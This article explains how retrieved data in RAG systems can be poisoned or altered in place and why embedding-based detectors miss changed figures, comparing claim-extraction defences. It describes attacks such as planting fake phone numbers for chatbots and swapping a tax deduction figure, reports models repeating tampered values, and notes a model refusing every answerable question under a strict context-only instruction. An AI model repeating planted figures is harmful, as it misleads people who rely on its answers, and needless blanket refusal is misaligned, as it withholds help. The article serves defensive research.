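# Detecting altered figures and facts in retrieved data by checking sources against each other

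## What does it mean to alter the data a language model retrieves?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using passages that software fetches from a document collection, called the corpus, as well as what the model learned in training. This lets the model use private documents and documents newer than its training data, but it also gives anyone who can change documents in the corpus a way to change the answers. Some defences try to catch such changes by cross-checking, in which software extracts individual claims, especially numbers, from a document and compares them with claims about the same thing in other documents.

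Many of the examples come from tax and benefits advice, where a single wrong figure can cost the reader money. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026), which describes a detector for government documents, cites a US Government Accountability Office count of 89 RAG services for the public across 28 federal agencies in fiscal year 2025.

### From question to answer

Suppose a person asks such a service how large the standard deduction is for a single filer. (The standard deduction is the amount a US taxpayer may subtract from income before tax without listing individual expenses.)

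Before anyone asks a question, software splits the documents into passages short enough to search and to give to a model. Patil split five publications from the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), at headings and changes of topic, and got 2,742 passages. An embedding model then converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts on similar topics have embeddings that are close together. *In RAG We Trust* (Fasolino, 2026) describes a pipeline that runs on a machine with 8 GB of memory. The pipeline's embedding model, MiniLM, produces 384 numbers per passage.

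When the question comes in, the same embedding model converts it too, and a retriever ranks the passages by cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two embeddings point in the same direction:

sim(q, d) = (e_q · e_d) / (‖e_q‖ × ‖e_d‖)

Here e_q and e_d are the embeddings of the question and the passage. The numerator multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. With two numbers per embedding, for example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way and score 1, while (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96.

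The retriever keeps the few best passages, three in Fasolino's system. Software pastes these passages, called the context, into a prompt with the question and some instructions, and the model writes an answer. Fasolino instructed the model to answer only from the context and to reply "Not enough information" if the context didn't contain the answer.

No step in this sequence tests whether a passage is true. Similarity measures topic, and a passage that gives the wrong deduction is as on-topic as one that gives the right deduction.

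### Three ways for a wrong value to get in

An attacker can add new documents to the corpus, which is poisoning in the strict sense. Most research on RAG security studies this case. Patil cites the PoisonedRAG attack, which succeeded more than 90% of the time after its designers injected five malicious texts. The attacker only needs a way to publish in a source the system searches, and doesn't need access to the genuine documents.

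Scammers already poison the open web with wrong numbers. In September 2026, the Israeli business newspaper Globes (2026) reported in *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* that scammers run automated campaigns to publish fake customer-service telephone numbers so that chatbots and AI search summaries will pick them up. A traveller who asks how to cancel a flight gets an official-looking number for a professional-sounding call centre that charges far more than the airline would. Researchers Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz detected active attacks on 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase. Thousands of new posts appear daily on social media and on government and university websites, and AI systems continue to use cached copies after a site deletes the original.

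Google told the researchers that misleading AI output fell outside its programme for rewarding vulnerability reports. OpenAI closed their report as not reproducible, saying that a model's answers vary from one query to the next. Lasker remarked that people trust these numbers partly because several sources appear to corroborate them. The scammers had planted those sources too, which is worrying for anyone who hopes to catch wrong numbers by comparing sources.

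In-place alteration means changing a value inside a document that the corpus already holds and leaving the rest of the document genuine. Patil's attacker is an insider with valid credentials, or an outsider who has stolen them, who changes a dollar amount by $50 to $5,000 or a number by as little as one unit. The altered document will pass a signature check because the insider can sign it. Fasolino considers an attacker who controls a cache, or the software that renders the text, and rewrites passages after retrieval but before they reach the model. In this variant, the stored file may remain intact.

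None of Patil, Fasolino or Globes reports a public case of somebody altering figures inside an official corpus. The nearest precedent Patil offers is the SolarWinds compromise, in which attackers gained access to a trusted software supplier but falsified no figures. So the evidence for in-place alteration is experimental, whereas the planted telephone numbers have already cost callers money.

A retrieved value can also be wrong because it is out of date. Presenting last year's tax deduction as this year's misleads a taxpayer just as a forged figure would, even though the old figure may come from an authentic publication. Patil considers an attacker who supplies old figures on purpose, but the same error occurs when nobody removes superseded documents.

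The three routes leave different evidence for a cross-check. Poisoning leaves the genuine document in the corpus, where it contradicts the new one. In-place alteration overwrites the original figure, so detection depends on another document that states it. Outdated documents may well agree with one another, and if they outnumber the current one, a simple count of sources favours the old value.

### $15,000 becomes $15,500

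Patil's main example is a sentence in an official text that gives the standard deduction for single filers as $15,000. The attacker changes the figure to $15,500, which is 3.3% higher and just as round, and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. People would notice an error such as $150,000, but few know the right amount well enough to question $15,500. Somebody who asks a chatbot sees only the one figure and has nothing to compare it with. Detectors that rely on text similarity do little better, because the altered passage is almost identical to the original. Patil measured a cosine similarity of 0.9997 between the two.

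The real deduction also changes by amounts of this size. According to the local newspaper Columbia Gorge News, a law passed in July 2025 raised the single filer's deduction for that tax year from $15,000 to $15,750. The IRS (2025) set it at $16,100 for 2026, and *IRS unveils 2027 tax changes* (Higham, 2026) gives $16,600 for 2027. These are increases of $750, $350 and $500. A reader who vaguely remembers a recent increase would find $15,500 believable.

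Patil's example itself presents an outdated value as current. Its "correct" figure, $15,000, had already been replaced by $15,750 under a 2025 law when the paper appeared in 2026. The example still works as an illustration if the reader treats $15,000 as the true value.

Patil's totals count the whole $500 difference as harm for each successful attack of this kind. The loss in tax is smaller, because a deduction reduces taxable income rather than the tax bill itself. Someone who wrongly deducts an extra $500 underpays by $60 at the 12% rate or $110 at the 22% rate, before any penalty. But a public service gives the same answer to everyone who asks, so many people could make the same mistake.

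### How to score an attack and a defence

Three rates describe how well a system handles altered data, and any one of them can mislead on its own. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed under a study's own scoring rule. The false alarm rate is the share of unaltered claims or passages that a detector flags. The refusal rate is the share of questions the system declines to answer.

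Suppose a system must answer ten questions, each from a single passage, and an attacker has altered the figures in five of the passages. If a detector flags a passage, the system refuses to answer. Otherwise, the model repeats the figure it reads. An attack succeeds if the system gives the altered figure.

| System | Attack success rate | False alarm rate | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 5 of 5 (100%) | 0 of 5 (0%) | 0 of 10 (0%) |
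| Detector flags four altered passages and one sound one | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Detector flags everything | 0 of 5 (0%) | 5 of 5 (100%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |

The system in the bottom row has an attack success rate of 0%, the best possible score, but it is useless, and an attacker who only wanted to stop people from getting answers would have succeeded. If every lost correct answer counts as a success for the attacker, the rate rises from 0% to 100% for the bottom row and from 20% to 100% for the middle row, because under both systems none of the five people who asked about an altered figure got the right answer. A published attack success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows how refusals were counted.

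### Models repeat what they read

Patil ran a simple test on TinyLlama, a very small model with 1.1 billion parameters. In each of eight question-and-answer scenarios, the context contained one altered government figure, such as a standard deduction of $15,500 or a monthly benefit of $993 instead of $943. TinyLlama gave the altered figure all eight times. Eight trials on a weak model show that the attack can work, but they are little evidence of how often it would work elsewhere.

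Fasolino's experiment is larger and more careful, partly because a programming error in the first version put one corrupted passage into every supposedly clean run. Fasolino withdrew several of the original claims and repeated the measurement with 1,911 generated answers. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to 4 bits per parameter to run on modest hardware. The questions were about well-known people and places, and the passages came from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, plus ten that Fasolino wrote. Fasolino altered the retrieved text using simple rules that swapped a name, changed a number or inserted a negation.

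Fasolino calls a run "fooled" if the model answered correctly from the clean passages but not from the altered ones. With none of the three passages altered, the fooled rate was 0.4%. It rose to 35.7% with one altered passage, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three. These estimates are imprecise because there were only 37 distinct questions. The 95% interval for three altered passages runs from 51.5% to 92.0%.

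Answers counted as "fooled" include refusals, which account for much of the rise. The share of answers in which the model declined to commit rose from 31.3% with nothing altered to 62.9% with everything altered. The planted value appeared in 10.8% of answers with one altered passage, 23.5% with two and 15.2% with three. In 57.6% of the answers that contained a planted value, the model also declined to commit, calling the context insufficient after quoting the false figure, so a reader would still see that figure.

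When only numbers were altered, the planted figure appeared in 16% of answers after one altered passage, 32% after two and 100% after three. The 100% comes from only about nine runs, because most of the retrieved sentences contained no number to change. The 16% and 32% are hard to compare with Patil's eight out of eight, because Fasolino applied the number rule to every question, including those that do not ask for a number, and left at least one passage intact in those runs.

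A control experiment helps explain why the model followed the tampered passages. Without any context, and told to use its own knowledge, it answered 83.7% of the questions correctly. Given three true but irrelevant passages and the usual instruction to answer only from the context, it refused all 147 times, even though it could have answered many of the questions from its own knowledge. An operator who gives that instruction to stop a model from inventing facts also keeps it from using that knowledge, the one independent source that might have contradicted a tampered passage.

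Larger models also follow corrupted documents, but to very different degrees. In *RAGSTRESS*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) tested five: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and DeepSeek R1. They had a language model rewrite each question in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects, as a short reference article that states the correct answer. They then produced corrupted versions of every article, for a total of 182,546 documents, and asked each model 700 questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the corrupted conditions averaged over three levels of severity.

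| Model | No documents | Clean documents | Numeric typos | Answer replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 99.4 | 92.2 | 52.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 99.7 | 96.2 | 74.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1 | 99.9 | 95.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 29.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 98.6 | 88.6 | 27.2 |

Numeric typos look almost harmless here, lowering scores by between 3.5 and 10.0 percentage points, because Yang and colleagues scored only the letter of the option a model chose. Each typo dropped, added or transposed a digit in the correct answer, but the article still gave the right option's letter. A model could read that the answer was "B", ignore the damaged number beside it and get full marks. Someone who asks for the standard deduction has no lettered options and depends on the number itself.

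The last column is closer to the tax example, because there the article states a plausible wrong answer in the same authoritative tone. Accuracy fell by 25 to 71 points, and all five models did worse than they had with no documents. What a model knew beforehand was a poor guide to how well it resisted the wrong answer. Qwen3-32B was more accurate than Opus 4.6 without documents but almost 45 points less accurate with these articles.

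Yang and colleagues also let the models search the whole mixed corpus, where about 79% of the retrieved passages were corrupted. Accuracy then ranged from 74.7% for Llama to 95.0% for Opus 4.6, far above the results with replaced answers alone. Part of that recovery is an artefact, since half of the corrupted versions contained only typos or irrelevant padding and still pointed to the right option. But the models also had accurate passages to compare with the false ones, which they would not have if someone altered the only document on a subject in place.

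## Why do detectors based on text similarity miss a changed figure?

In the second version of RAGShield, Patil argued that embeddings hardly register a changed number, so a detector has to extract the figures and compare them directly. Patil had built the first version, released in April 2026, around comparing embeddings, which takes little extra computation because a RAG system already has one for every passage. Patil had written that these comparisons catch even a change from $15,000 to $15,500.

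### Three checks on new documents

The first RAGShield ran three checks on each document that entered the corpus, all of them based on cosine similarity.

The contradiction check compared the new document with every existing document in the most trusted class, which included the Federal Register and the US Code. It raised a flag if any similarity score fell between 0.55 and 0.92. Patil reasoned that a forged document would be similar but not identical to a genuine one, because it would cover the same topic but make different claims.

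The corroboration check counted existing documents with a similarity of at least 0.75 to the new one, and flagged the new document if there were too few. A real policy change usually appears in several places, such as a regulation, an agency's guidance and a Federal Register notice, so a sweeping claim in only one document is suspicious.

The claim-magnitude check averaged the embeddings of the existing documents on a topic and raised a flag if the new document's similarity to that average was below 0.70. Despite its name, this check used no magnitudes. It measured how unusual a document's text was for its topic, on the assumption that a changed figure would make the text more unusual. (The second version works with extracted values instead.)

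Suppose an attacker adds a copy of the genuine passage about the standard deduction and changes only the figure. The copy has a similarity of 0.9997 to the original.

| Check | Condition for a flag | Result for the $15,500 copy |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Similarity to an authoritative document between 0.55 and 0.92 | No flag: 0.9997 is above the range |
| Corroboration | Too few documents with a similarity of 0.75 or more | No flag: the genuine passage counts as support, as do its neighbours |
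| Claim magnitude | Similarity to the topic average below 0.70 | No flag: the copy is about as typical as the genuine passage |

The corroboration check gets things backwards here, because it counts the passage that contradicts the copy as evidence for it.

The edit has little effect on the claim-magnitude check. A cosine of 0.9997 between the genuine passage and the altered copy corresponds to an angle of 1.4 degrees. If the genuine passage has a similarity of 0.85 to the topic average, the copy's similarity must lie between 0.837 and 0.863. The edit could push a passage below 0.70 only if the genuine version was already below about 0.717.

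The contradiction check might still flag the altered passage because of another authoritative document on the same topic, say one with a similarity of 0.80. But the genuine passage is almost as similar to that document, so the check would flag it too. Two genuine documents that discuss one subject in different words often have a similarity in this range.

Patil nevertheless reported that no attack got past the checks in the main test of the first version. That test added 63 attack documents to 500 Wikipedia passages, and 20 of the 63 came from a simulated attacker who knew how the checks worked. The test description lists no legitimate new documents, so the checks may have responded to false content or simply to new text on a familiar topic. The reported false alarm rate of 0% is therefore weak evidence of how they would treat a genuine update.

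Results of this kind also depend heavily on how crude the errors are. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) tested a detector that combined embedding similarity with two related scores. The study used false answers from language models rather than altered sources, and Sinha set the detector's threshold to catch about 95% of them. When the false answers were answers to other questions, the detector raised no false alarms. On HaluEval, a dataset of plausible errors written by ChatGPT, it also flagged every correct answer, as did embedding similarity alone. On RAGTruth, which contains errors from six models, it flagged 88% of correct answers.

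Sinha also asked a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to read the HaluEval texts and judge the answers. It caught 67% of the plausible errors and wrongly flagged 7% of the correct answers. Sinha estimated that embeddings set to catch the same share of errors would still wrongly flag about 78% of the correct answers.

### Why edits in place got through

Patil tested in-place alteration separately in the first version, and 17.5% of the attacks succeeded. The altered passages had an average similarity of 0.9964 to the originals. The three checks ran only on newly added documents, so they never examined the altered passages. Patil described this as a basic limit of any defence that checks documents only as they enter the corpus, and proposed storing a cryptographic fingerprint of each document to detect later changes. However, an authorised annual update would change the fingerprint too.

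Running the three checks again after every edit would have helped little. The altered passage has nearly the same similarity to every other document as the genuine passage had, so a rule that uses only those similarities will almost always flag both passages or neither, whatever its thresholds.

### Why one number hardly moves an embedding

An embedding model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each. Many models, including the MiniLM model that Patil used, then average the token vectors to get the embedding of the whole passage:

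m = (h_1 + h_2 + … + h_n) / n

Here h_1 to h_n are the token vectors and m is their average. In the second version of RAGShield, Patil argued that a changed figure affects so small a part of this average that the embedding barely moves. If an edit changes only the vector h_k, to h_k′, the average moves by

‖m′ − m‖ = ‖h_k′ − h_k‖ / n

Suppose the passage has 100 tokens and every token vector has length 1. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, when they point in opposite directions, so changing one token moves the average by at most 2/100, or 0.02. If the average has a length close to 1, the cosine similarity between the old and new embeddings can't fall below about 0.9998.

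The similarity could fall further if the token vectors point in varied directions, because their average is then shorter. With an average of length 0.5, it could fall to 0.9992. A number also has more weight in a short text. In a sentence of 10 tokens, the average could move by 0.2 and the similarity could fall to 0.98.

Patil then used two embedding models to compare 174 pairs of passages that differed in a figure. The embeddings hardly differed within each pair, and larger changes to the figure did not make them differ more. In another 100 pairs, from real IRS publications, the average cosine similarity was 0.9996 and the lowest was 0.9974. Patil tried detection thresholds of 0.05 and 0.08 on the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity), and neither caught any of these 100 pairs. The largest distance was 0.0026, about a twentieth of the lower threshold.

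A larger change to a figure does not produce a larger shift, because the averaging formula does not account for the size of a number. Replacing $15,000 with $65,000 changes one digit, and so does replacing it with $15,500.

Patil's results for a detector that used only embeddings fit this explanation. Patil took 86 figures from the IRS publications and altered each in five ways. Four edits added $1, $100, $500 and $1,000, and the fifth lowered the figure by about 3% to imitate the previous year's value. The detector missed 351 of the 430 alterations. It caught 18.6% of the $1 additions, the same share of the reductions, and 18.2% of the larger additions.

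If the detector were responding to the edits, it should have caught a change of $1,000 more often than a change of $1. Its detection rate was nearly constant, which suggests that about 16 of the 86 cases triggered it however much the number changed. Those passages might well have triggered it without any edit, in which case the 79 apparent successes were false alarms.

### The proof needs another assumption

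Modern embedding models are transformers, in which a step called self-attention recomputes each token's vector as a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens. Changing the number can therefore also change the vectors for "standard", "deduction" and every other word in the passage, whereas the 100-token example assumes that the other 99 vectors stay fixed. If all 100 vectors could move by up to 2, so could their average, and the bound would guarantee nothing.

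Patil's bound therefore needs an extra assumption about how far a changed token can move the vectors of the others. Such a limit is called a Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of the change in a function's output to the change in its input. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) explains that standard self-attention has no Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs, but does have one if the inputs stay within a bounded range. Transformers usually keep them within one by rescaling the vectors before or after each attention step.

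Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) proved in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that, for bounded inputs, the constant is at most C√n, where n is the number of tokens and C depends on the model and the range of the inputs. They showed that the constant can grow in proportion to √n, except in very long texts, where a separate limit applies that does not depend on length. In tests with ordinary text on the language models BERT and GPT-2, they found that it grew more slowly, at roughly n^(1/4).

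These results allow a rough repair of the averaging argument for a single attention layer. Let δ be the change in one token's input vector and L the Lipschitz constant. The combined change in all the output vectors, measured as the square root of the sum of their squared changes, is at most Lδ. The average of the n output vectors then moves by at most

Lδ / √n

If L grows like √n, this limit does not shrink as the passage gets longer. If L grows like n^(1/4), the limit shrinks slowly. Making a passage 16 times longer halves the limit, whereas under the original argument it would be divided by 16. A full model stacks several layers, which can loosen the limit further.

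Averaging helps explain the small shifts, but it does not prove that every changed figure produces one. The limits describe worst cases, and an ordinary edit may cause a much smaller shift. Patil's measurements do not depend on the proof, and they show tiny shifts in the passages and models tested, even though the other token vectors could also change.

### What a gap of "1,459 times" means

Patil compares changes in figures with changes in embeddings and reports a mean "sensitivity gap" of 1,459 times. The two quantities have no common scale, so the size of the ratio depends on the measures chosen.

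The standard deduction example has a change of $500 on $15,000 and a cosine similarity of 0.9997. Here are three ways to calculate a gap from those same numbers:

| Change in the figure | Change in the embedding | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 (in per cent) | 0.0003 (cosine distance) | About 11,000 |
| 0.033 (as a fraction) | 0.0003 (cosine distance) | About 110 |
| 0.033 (as a fraction) | 0.0245 (straight-line distance) | About 1.4 |

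The bottom row gives the straight-line distance between the two embeddings after scaling both to length 1. For small movements, cosine distance is about half the square of this distance, so it is much smaller. By the straight-line measure, a 3.3% change in the figure moved the embedding by 2.4% of its length, which is a similar proportion.

The ratio also depends on the size of the edit. If someone raises the deduction tenfold, to $150,000, and the shift stays at 0.0003, the ratio in the middle row rises from about 110 to 30,000. An average over many edits therefore depends on how many large ones the test included, so the figure of 1,459 does not mean that a detector that reads the numbers is 1,459 times better.

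For detection, what matters is whether a changed figure moves an embedding further than harmless differences between documents do.

### Honest rewording moves an embedding further

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a guard from a working AI agent system. The guard compared rewritten instructions with the originals and raised an alarm if the cosine similarity fell below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it missed all of them. Their similarities ranged from 0.832 to 0.9997. In one case, an instruction to withhold a study drug from patients with chest tightness became an instruction to administer it, and the similarity was still 0.9608.

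A threshold strict enough to catch an edit with a similarity of 0.9997 would have caused false alarms. Frias also gave the guard 15 rewrites that preserved the meaning, and their similarities ranged from 0.869 to 0.993, so that threshold would have flagged all of them.

Frias measured the problem with AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful edit lies further from its original than a randomly chosen faithful rewrite does. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. For edits that changed a quantity or unit, the guard scored 0.160 on one set of texts and 0.067 on another. It did worse than guessing because falsifying a quantity may change only one word, while faithfully restating a sentence changes many.

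Embeddings did better when Frias removed this difference by using pairs with equal word overlap. The two best of nine model configurations then separated reversed instructions from paraphrases with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90, so embeddings can capture some meaning beyond the choice of words. But each condition had only ten pairs, and the reversed pairs contained opposite instructions rather than slightly different figures. Documents in a real corpus also vary in wording for many innocent reasons, and a detector can't hold that variation constant.

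### How much do embeddings record about numbers?

Two studies tested embedding models on numbers directly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) built a dataset, EmbedNum-1K, from 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. For example, one question asks who owns over 15% of a company, and its answers give the same investor either a 20% or a 5% stake. A model passes if its embedding of the question is closer to the answer that meets the condition.

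The 13 models averaged 54% across 18 ways of writing the numbers, where guessing would give 50%. Models derived from large language models averaged 56%, against 51% for older designs. The models scored 62% on simple decimals such as 0.8, but only 50.0% on four-digit whole numbers and about 50.5% on numbers with a comma, such as 3,035, which is how tax publications usually write dollar amounts. Deng and colleagues suggest that the way models split numbers is part of the problem, since a model may break "1,100" into "1", a comma and "100". Writing numbers out as words helped most models only slightly.

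In another experiment, which is closer to tampering, they wrote the same sentence about a shareholding with every whole number from 1 to 1,000 and compared the embeddings of neighbouring versions. The similarity scores clustered near 1 and were higher than those between the numbers alone. Although the sentence was short, its other words outweighed the number in the embeddings.

EmbedNum-1K is in one respect harder than detecting an alteration, because a model has to place a number on the correct side of a threshold, whereas a detector only has to register that the number changed. A score near 50% therefore does not prove that the embedding did not change. The texts are also single synthetic sentences, not the longer passages that a RAG system retrieves.

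*Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) found a somewhat stronger signal. Opitz and Michail gave 24 models short phrases such as "5 meters" and tested whether phrases with closer values had more similar embeddings. The models ranked 68% of the pairs correctly on average, and the best ranked 75% correctly, compared again with 50% for guessing. Embeddings therefore contain some information about numerical value.

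However, much of the similarity comes from how the numbers are written. For 19 of the 24 models, embedding similarity followed shared characters or tokens more closely than numerical closeness. Two widely used models rated 2.5 metres as more similar to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres. MiniLM was one of the five exceptions overall, but its similarity also followed shared characters more closely for pairs of whole numbers. Changing $15,000 to $15,500 helps an attacker in both ways, because the amounts are close in value and differ by one character.

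Opitz and Michail tested whether the embedding contains a figure but cosine similarity is a poor way to detect it. They trained a simple model to give more weight to the useful parts of the embedding, but accuracy on new pairs rose only from 66.9% to 68.4%.

Deng and colleagues also trained a simple model to recover the number from a sentence's embedding, but their results don't establish whether the embedding retains it. They report values of adjusted R², a measure of how well predictions fit, between 1.01 and 4.98, but a meaningful value can't exceed 1. The likely cause is that the embeddings had more dimensions than the test had sentences, which makes the adjustment formula invalid.

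### Attempts at repair

Some researchers have tried to make retrieval models more sensitive to numbers. Fujimaki and Kato (2026), in *NumColBERT*, started from ColBERT, a retrieval model that keeps a separate vector for every token instead of averaging them. ColBERT matches each token in the query with the most similar token in the document and adds up the results:

S(Q, D) = Σ_i max_j (q_i · d_j)

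Here q_i and d_j are the vectors of the query's tokens and the document's tokens. A wrong number can still have little effect on the total score. Suppose a query has ten tokens, nine of which match perfectly and score 1 each. If the wrong number scores 0.9 and the right one scores 1, the totals are 9.9 and 10, a difference of 1%.

NumColBERT multiplies the vectors of numbers in the query by a learned factor, so that important numbers count for more. If the factor were 5 in this example, the totals would be 13.5 and 14. Fujimaki and Kato also trained the model with extra objectives on units, sizes and comparisons such as "more than".

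The tests used searches with numerical conditions in financial news (FinQuant) and medical records (MedQuant). The scores below are nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant results appear nearer the top of the first ten. DeepQuant is an earlier system that extracts quantities with a separate tool and scores them separately from the text.

| Model | FinQuant | MedQuant |
|---|---|---|
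| ColBERT, trained on the same data | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| DeepQuant | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| NumColBERT | 0.59 | 0.50 |

These improvements may not come entirely from comparing values. One of the training objectives pulls a query towards documents that match it, and Fujimaki and Kato tried several definitions of a match. Counting any document with the right unit as a match gave 0.592 on FinQuant, while requiring the number to meet the condition gave 0.580. The difference was not statistically significant, so this objective worked about as well when it ignored the value. NumColBERT also remained weaker than DeepQuant on "less than" conditions.

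The extra sensitivity made ordinary search somewhat worse. On MS MARCO, a large collection of web queries, ColBERT scored 0.376 on a measure of how high the first relevant result appears. NumColBERT scored 0.268 after training on financial data alone and 0.356 after training on both kinds of data.

Fujimaki and Kato did not test whether NumColBERT detects altered figures, and its design cannot be applied to that task directly. It amplifies numbers in the query, but a question such as "How large is the standard deduction?" contains no number to amplify. A detector would have to turn each suspect statement into a query, such as "standard deduction of $15,500", and then decide how to interpret a slightly lower score for the other documents.

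Similarity scores can still help find passages worth comparing. A score of 0.9997 strongly suggests that two passages are near-copies, and a word-by-word comparison will then find the one figure that differs. If a passage was edited in place, the corpus may no longer contain the original. The software then needs a saved copy, or another document that states the same figure in different words.

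## How are figures and facts extracted from text and compared?

When two documents state the same figure in different words, a word-by-word comparison doesn't help. One might read "the standard deduction for single filers is $15,000" and the other "if you are single, enter $15,000". Software has to identify that both sentences concern the same quantity before it can compare the numbers. The second version of RAGShield does this by turning each number into a structured claim.

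### From a sentence to a claim

Patil writes a claim in four parts:

c = (e, a, v, u)

Here e is the entity, a the attribute, v the value and u the unit. Both sentences above should give the claim ("standard deduction", "single filer", 15,000, US dollars). The claim key is the claim without its value. Two claims with the same key but different values may contradict each other.

The extractor relies on regular expressions, which are patterns that software matches against text. A pattern for money, for example, could match a dollar sign followed by digits and commas. The extractor handles each passage in five steps:

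1. It looks for a tax year and attaches that year to every claim in the passage.
2. It splits the passage into sentences.
3. It tests each sentence against 120 entity patterns, with specific patterns before general ones.
4. It gives each sentence without an entity one from elsewhere in the passage.
5. It looks in each sentence for one of 16 attributes, such as "married filing jointly", and records every amount there with the sentence's entity and attribute.

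The extractor found 2,205 numbers in the five IRS publications: 1,849 dollar amounts and 356 percentages. They came from 674 of the 2,742 passages, and the other passages contained none.

The borrowing in step 4 matters because tax publications often name a quantity once and then refer to it indirectly. Patil gives the example of a worksheet line, "Enter $12,000 if married filing jointly", which doesn't identify the $12,000. The software carries the most recent entity forward until a sentence names another. If no entity has been named yet, it searches the whole passage, and if that fails, it takes the first entity from a later sentence.

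Here is how the rule would treat a short invented passage:

| Sentence | Entity in the sentence | Entity assigned | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The standard deduction reduces your taxable income. | Standard deduction | Standard deduction | None |
| Enter $15,000 if you are single. | None | Standard deduction | Standard deduction, single filer, $15,000 |
| Keep a copy of this worksheet. | None | Standard deduction | None |
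| A replacement copy costs $50. | None | Standard deduction | Standard deduction, $50 |

The rule records the $15,000 correctly, but it also records a standard deduction of $50. The $50 is the price of a replacement copy, which no pattern recognises, so the rule keeps using the previous entity.

Patil added patterns and borrowing in stages and measured how many of the 2,205 numbers had an entity after each stage.

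| Stage | Patterns | Numbers with an entity | Numbers without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial patterns | 45 | 40.5% | 1,312 |
| Patterns for filing, retirement accounts, Social Security and adoption | 75 | 85.4% | 323 |
| Patterns for worksheets, railroad pensions and other topics | 100 | 87.1% | 285 |
| Borrowing from other sentences | 100 | 98.5% | 34 |
| Catch-all patterns | 120 | 99.8% | 5 |

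The paper calls borrowing the largest single improvement, but its counts don't support that. Borrowing added 11.4 percentage points, while the first 30 new patterns added 44.9. The order of the stages also affects these figures. Only 285 numbers still lacked an entity when Patil introduced borrowing, and it might have found entities for many more if it had come first.

### Finding an entity is not the same as finding the right one

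The 99.8% rate includes every number to which the software attached any entity, so the $50 replacement copy would count as a success. Patil also wrote the new patterns after categorizing the failures in these same five publications, so the rate shows how well the patterns fit those documents but provides little evidence of how they would perform on others.

Some numbers should not be attached to an entity. Of the 1,312 numbers that the initial patterns missed, about 138 (10.5%) came from examples and narrative calculations. If a publication explains a rule with an invented taxpayer who earns $40,000, that income is not a claim about tax law and should not be recorded. Attaching an entity to it would raise the detection rate but add a false claim to the database.

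Patil tested the correctness of extracted claims on a much smaller sample of 12 passages in the style of government documents, with 25 reference claims. The extractor produced 30 claims, including all 25 reference claims. Its recall (the share of reference claims it found) was 100%, and its precision (the share of its output that was correct) was 83.3%. With so few claims, a 95% interval for the precision runs from about 66% to 93%. Patil reports no precision for the IRS passages, which are harder because of their worksheets and examples.

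One of the extra claims was $31,000, the sum of the $23,500 limit for a US workplace retirement account and the extra $7,500 allowed for older workers. Patil counts it as an error, but a total like this can help catch alterations. If someone changes $23,500 to $24,500, the parts add up to $32,000 and no longer match the total. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), a benchmark of errors in financial documents, has separate categories for wrong totals and for figures that differ between sections of one document. Software can check for both without a second source.

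The comparison can still work when the extractor picks the wrong entity. If a document and its altered copy have the same wording, the extractor makes the same mistake in both, and the values still differ under the same wrong key. The comparison can fail when documents are worded differently, because the extractor may pick the right entity in one and the wrong one in the other. The software then fails to compare two claims about the same quantity, or compares claims about different quantities and reports a false contradiction. The 2,205 numbers in the IRS publications have only 199 distinct keys, an average of about 11 numbers per key. Some of those are repeats of one figure, but others may be different figures that the extractor could not tell apart.

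Two features of the design make such mix-ups more likely. The extractor carries over entities from earlier sentences, but not attributes, so it records "It is $15,000" after a sentence about single filers as a standard deduction with no filing status. The key also omits the tax year, even though the extractor records it, so the genuine deductions for 2025 and 2026, $15,750 and $16,100, would share a key and look like a contradiction. Adding the year to the key would fix this only if the extractor got the year right, but it assigns one year to a whole passage, even if the passage compares two years.

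If the software finds no claim with the same key, it searches more loosely. It first ignores the attribute, so a claim about single filers could be matched with the deduction for heads of household, which Patil gives as $22,500. If it still finds no match, it looks for amounts within 15% of the new one. For $15,500, that range is $13,175 to $17,825, which is wide enough to include many unrelated figures.

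### A fixed table of authoritative values

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis on UK building regulations, describes a defence that stored correct values from the official text in advance, in a table that later documents could not change. LightRAG, the question-answering system, builds a graph of entities and their relations from its documents, and the defence compared numbers in that graph with the table.

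Each row has a subject, a relation, a comparator, a value and a unit. A row for a narrow escape stair might be (escape stair, width, at least, 800, mm). RAGShield's claims have no comparator, so "at least 800 mm" and "at most 800 mm" would produce the same claim. An attacker could reverse the rule without changing the number. Comparators are common in regulations. Of the table's 145 rows, 64 use "at least" and 39 use "at most".

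For each question, the software looked for numbers in the graph with the same subject, relation and unit as a row in the table, and removed any that didn't satisfy the row's comparator. If the comparator was "at least 800 mm", for example, the software would remove a stated width of 700 mm and keep one of 900 mm.

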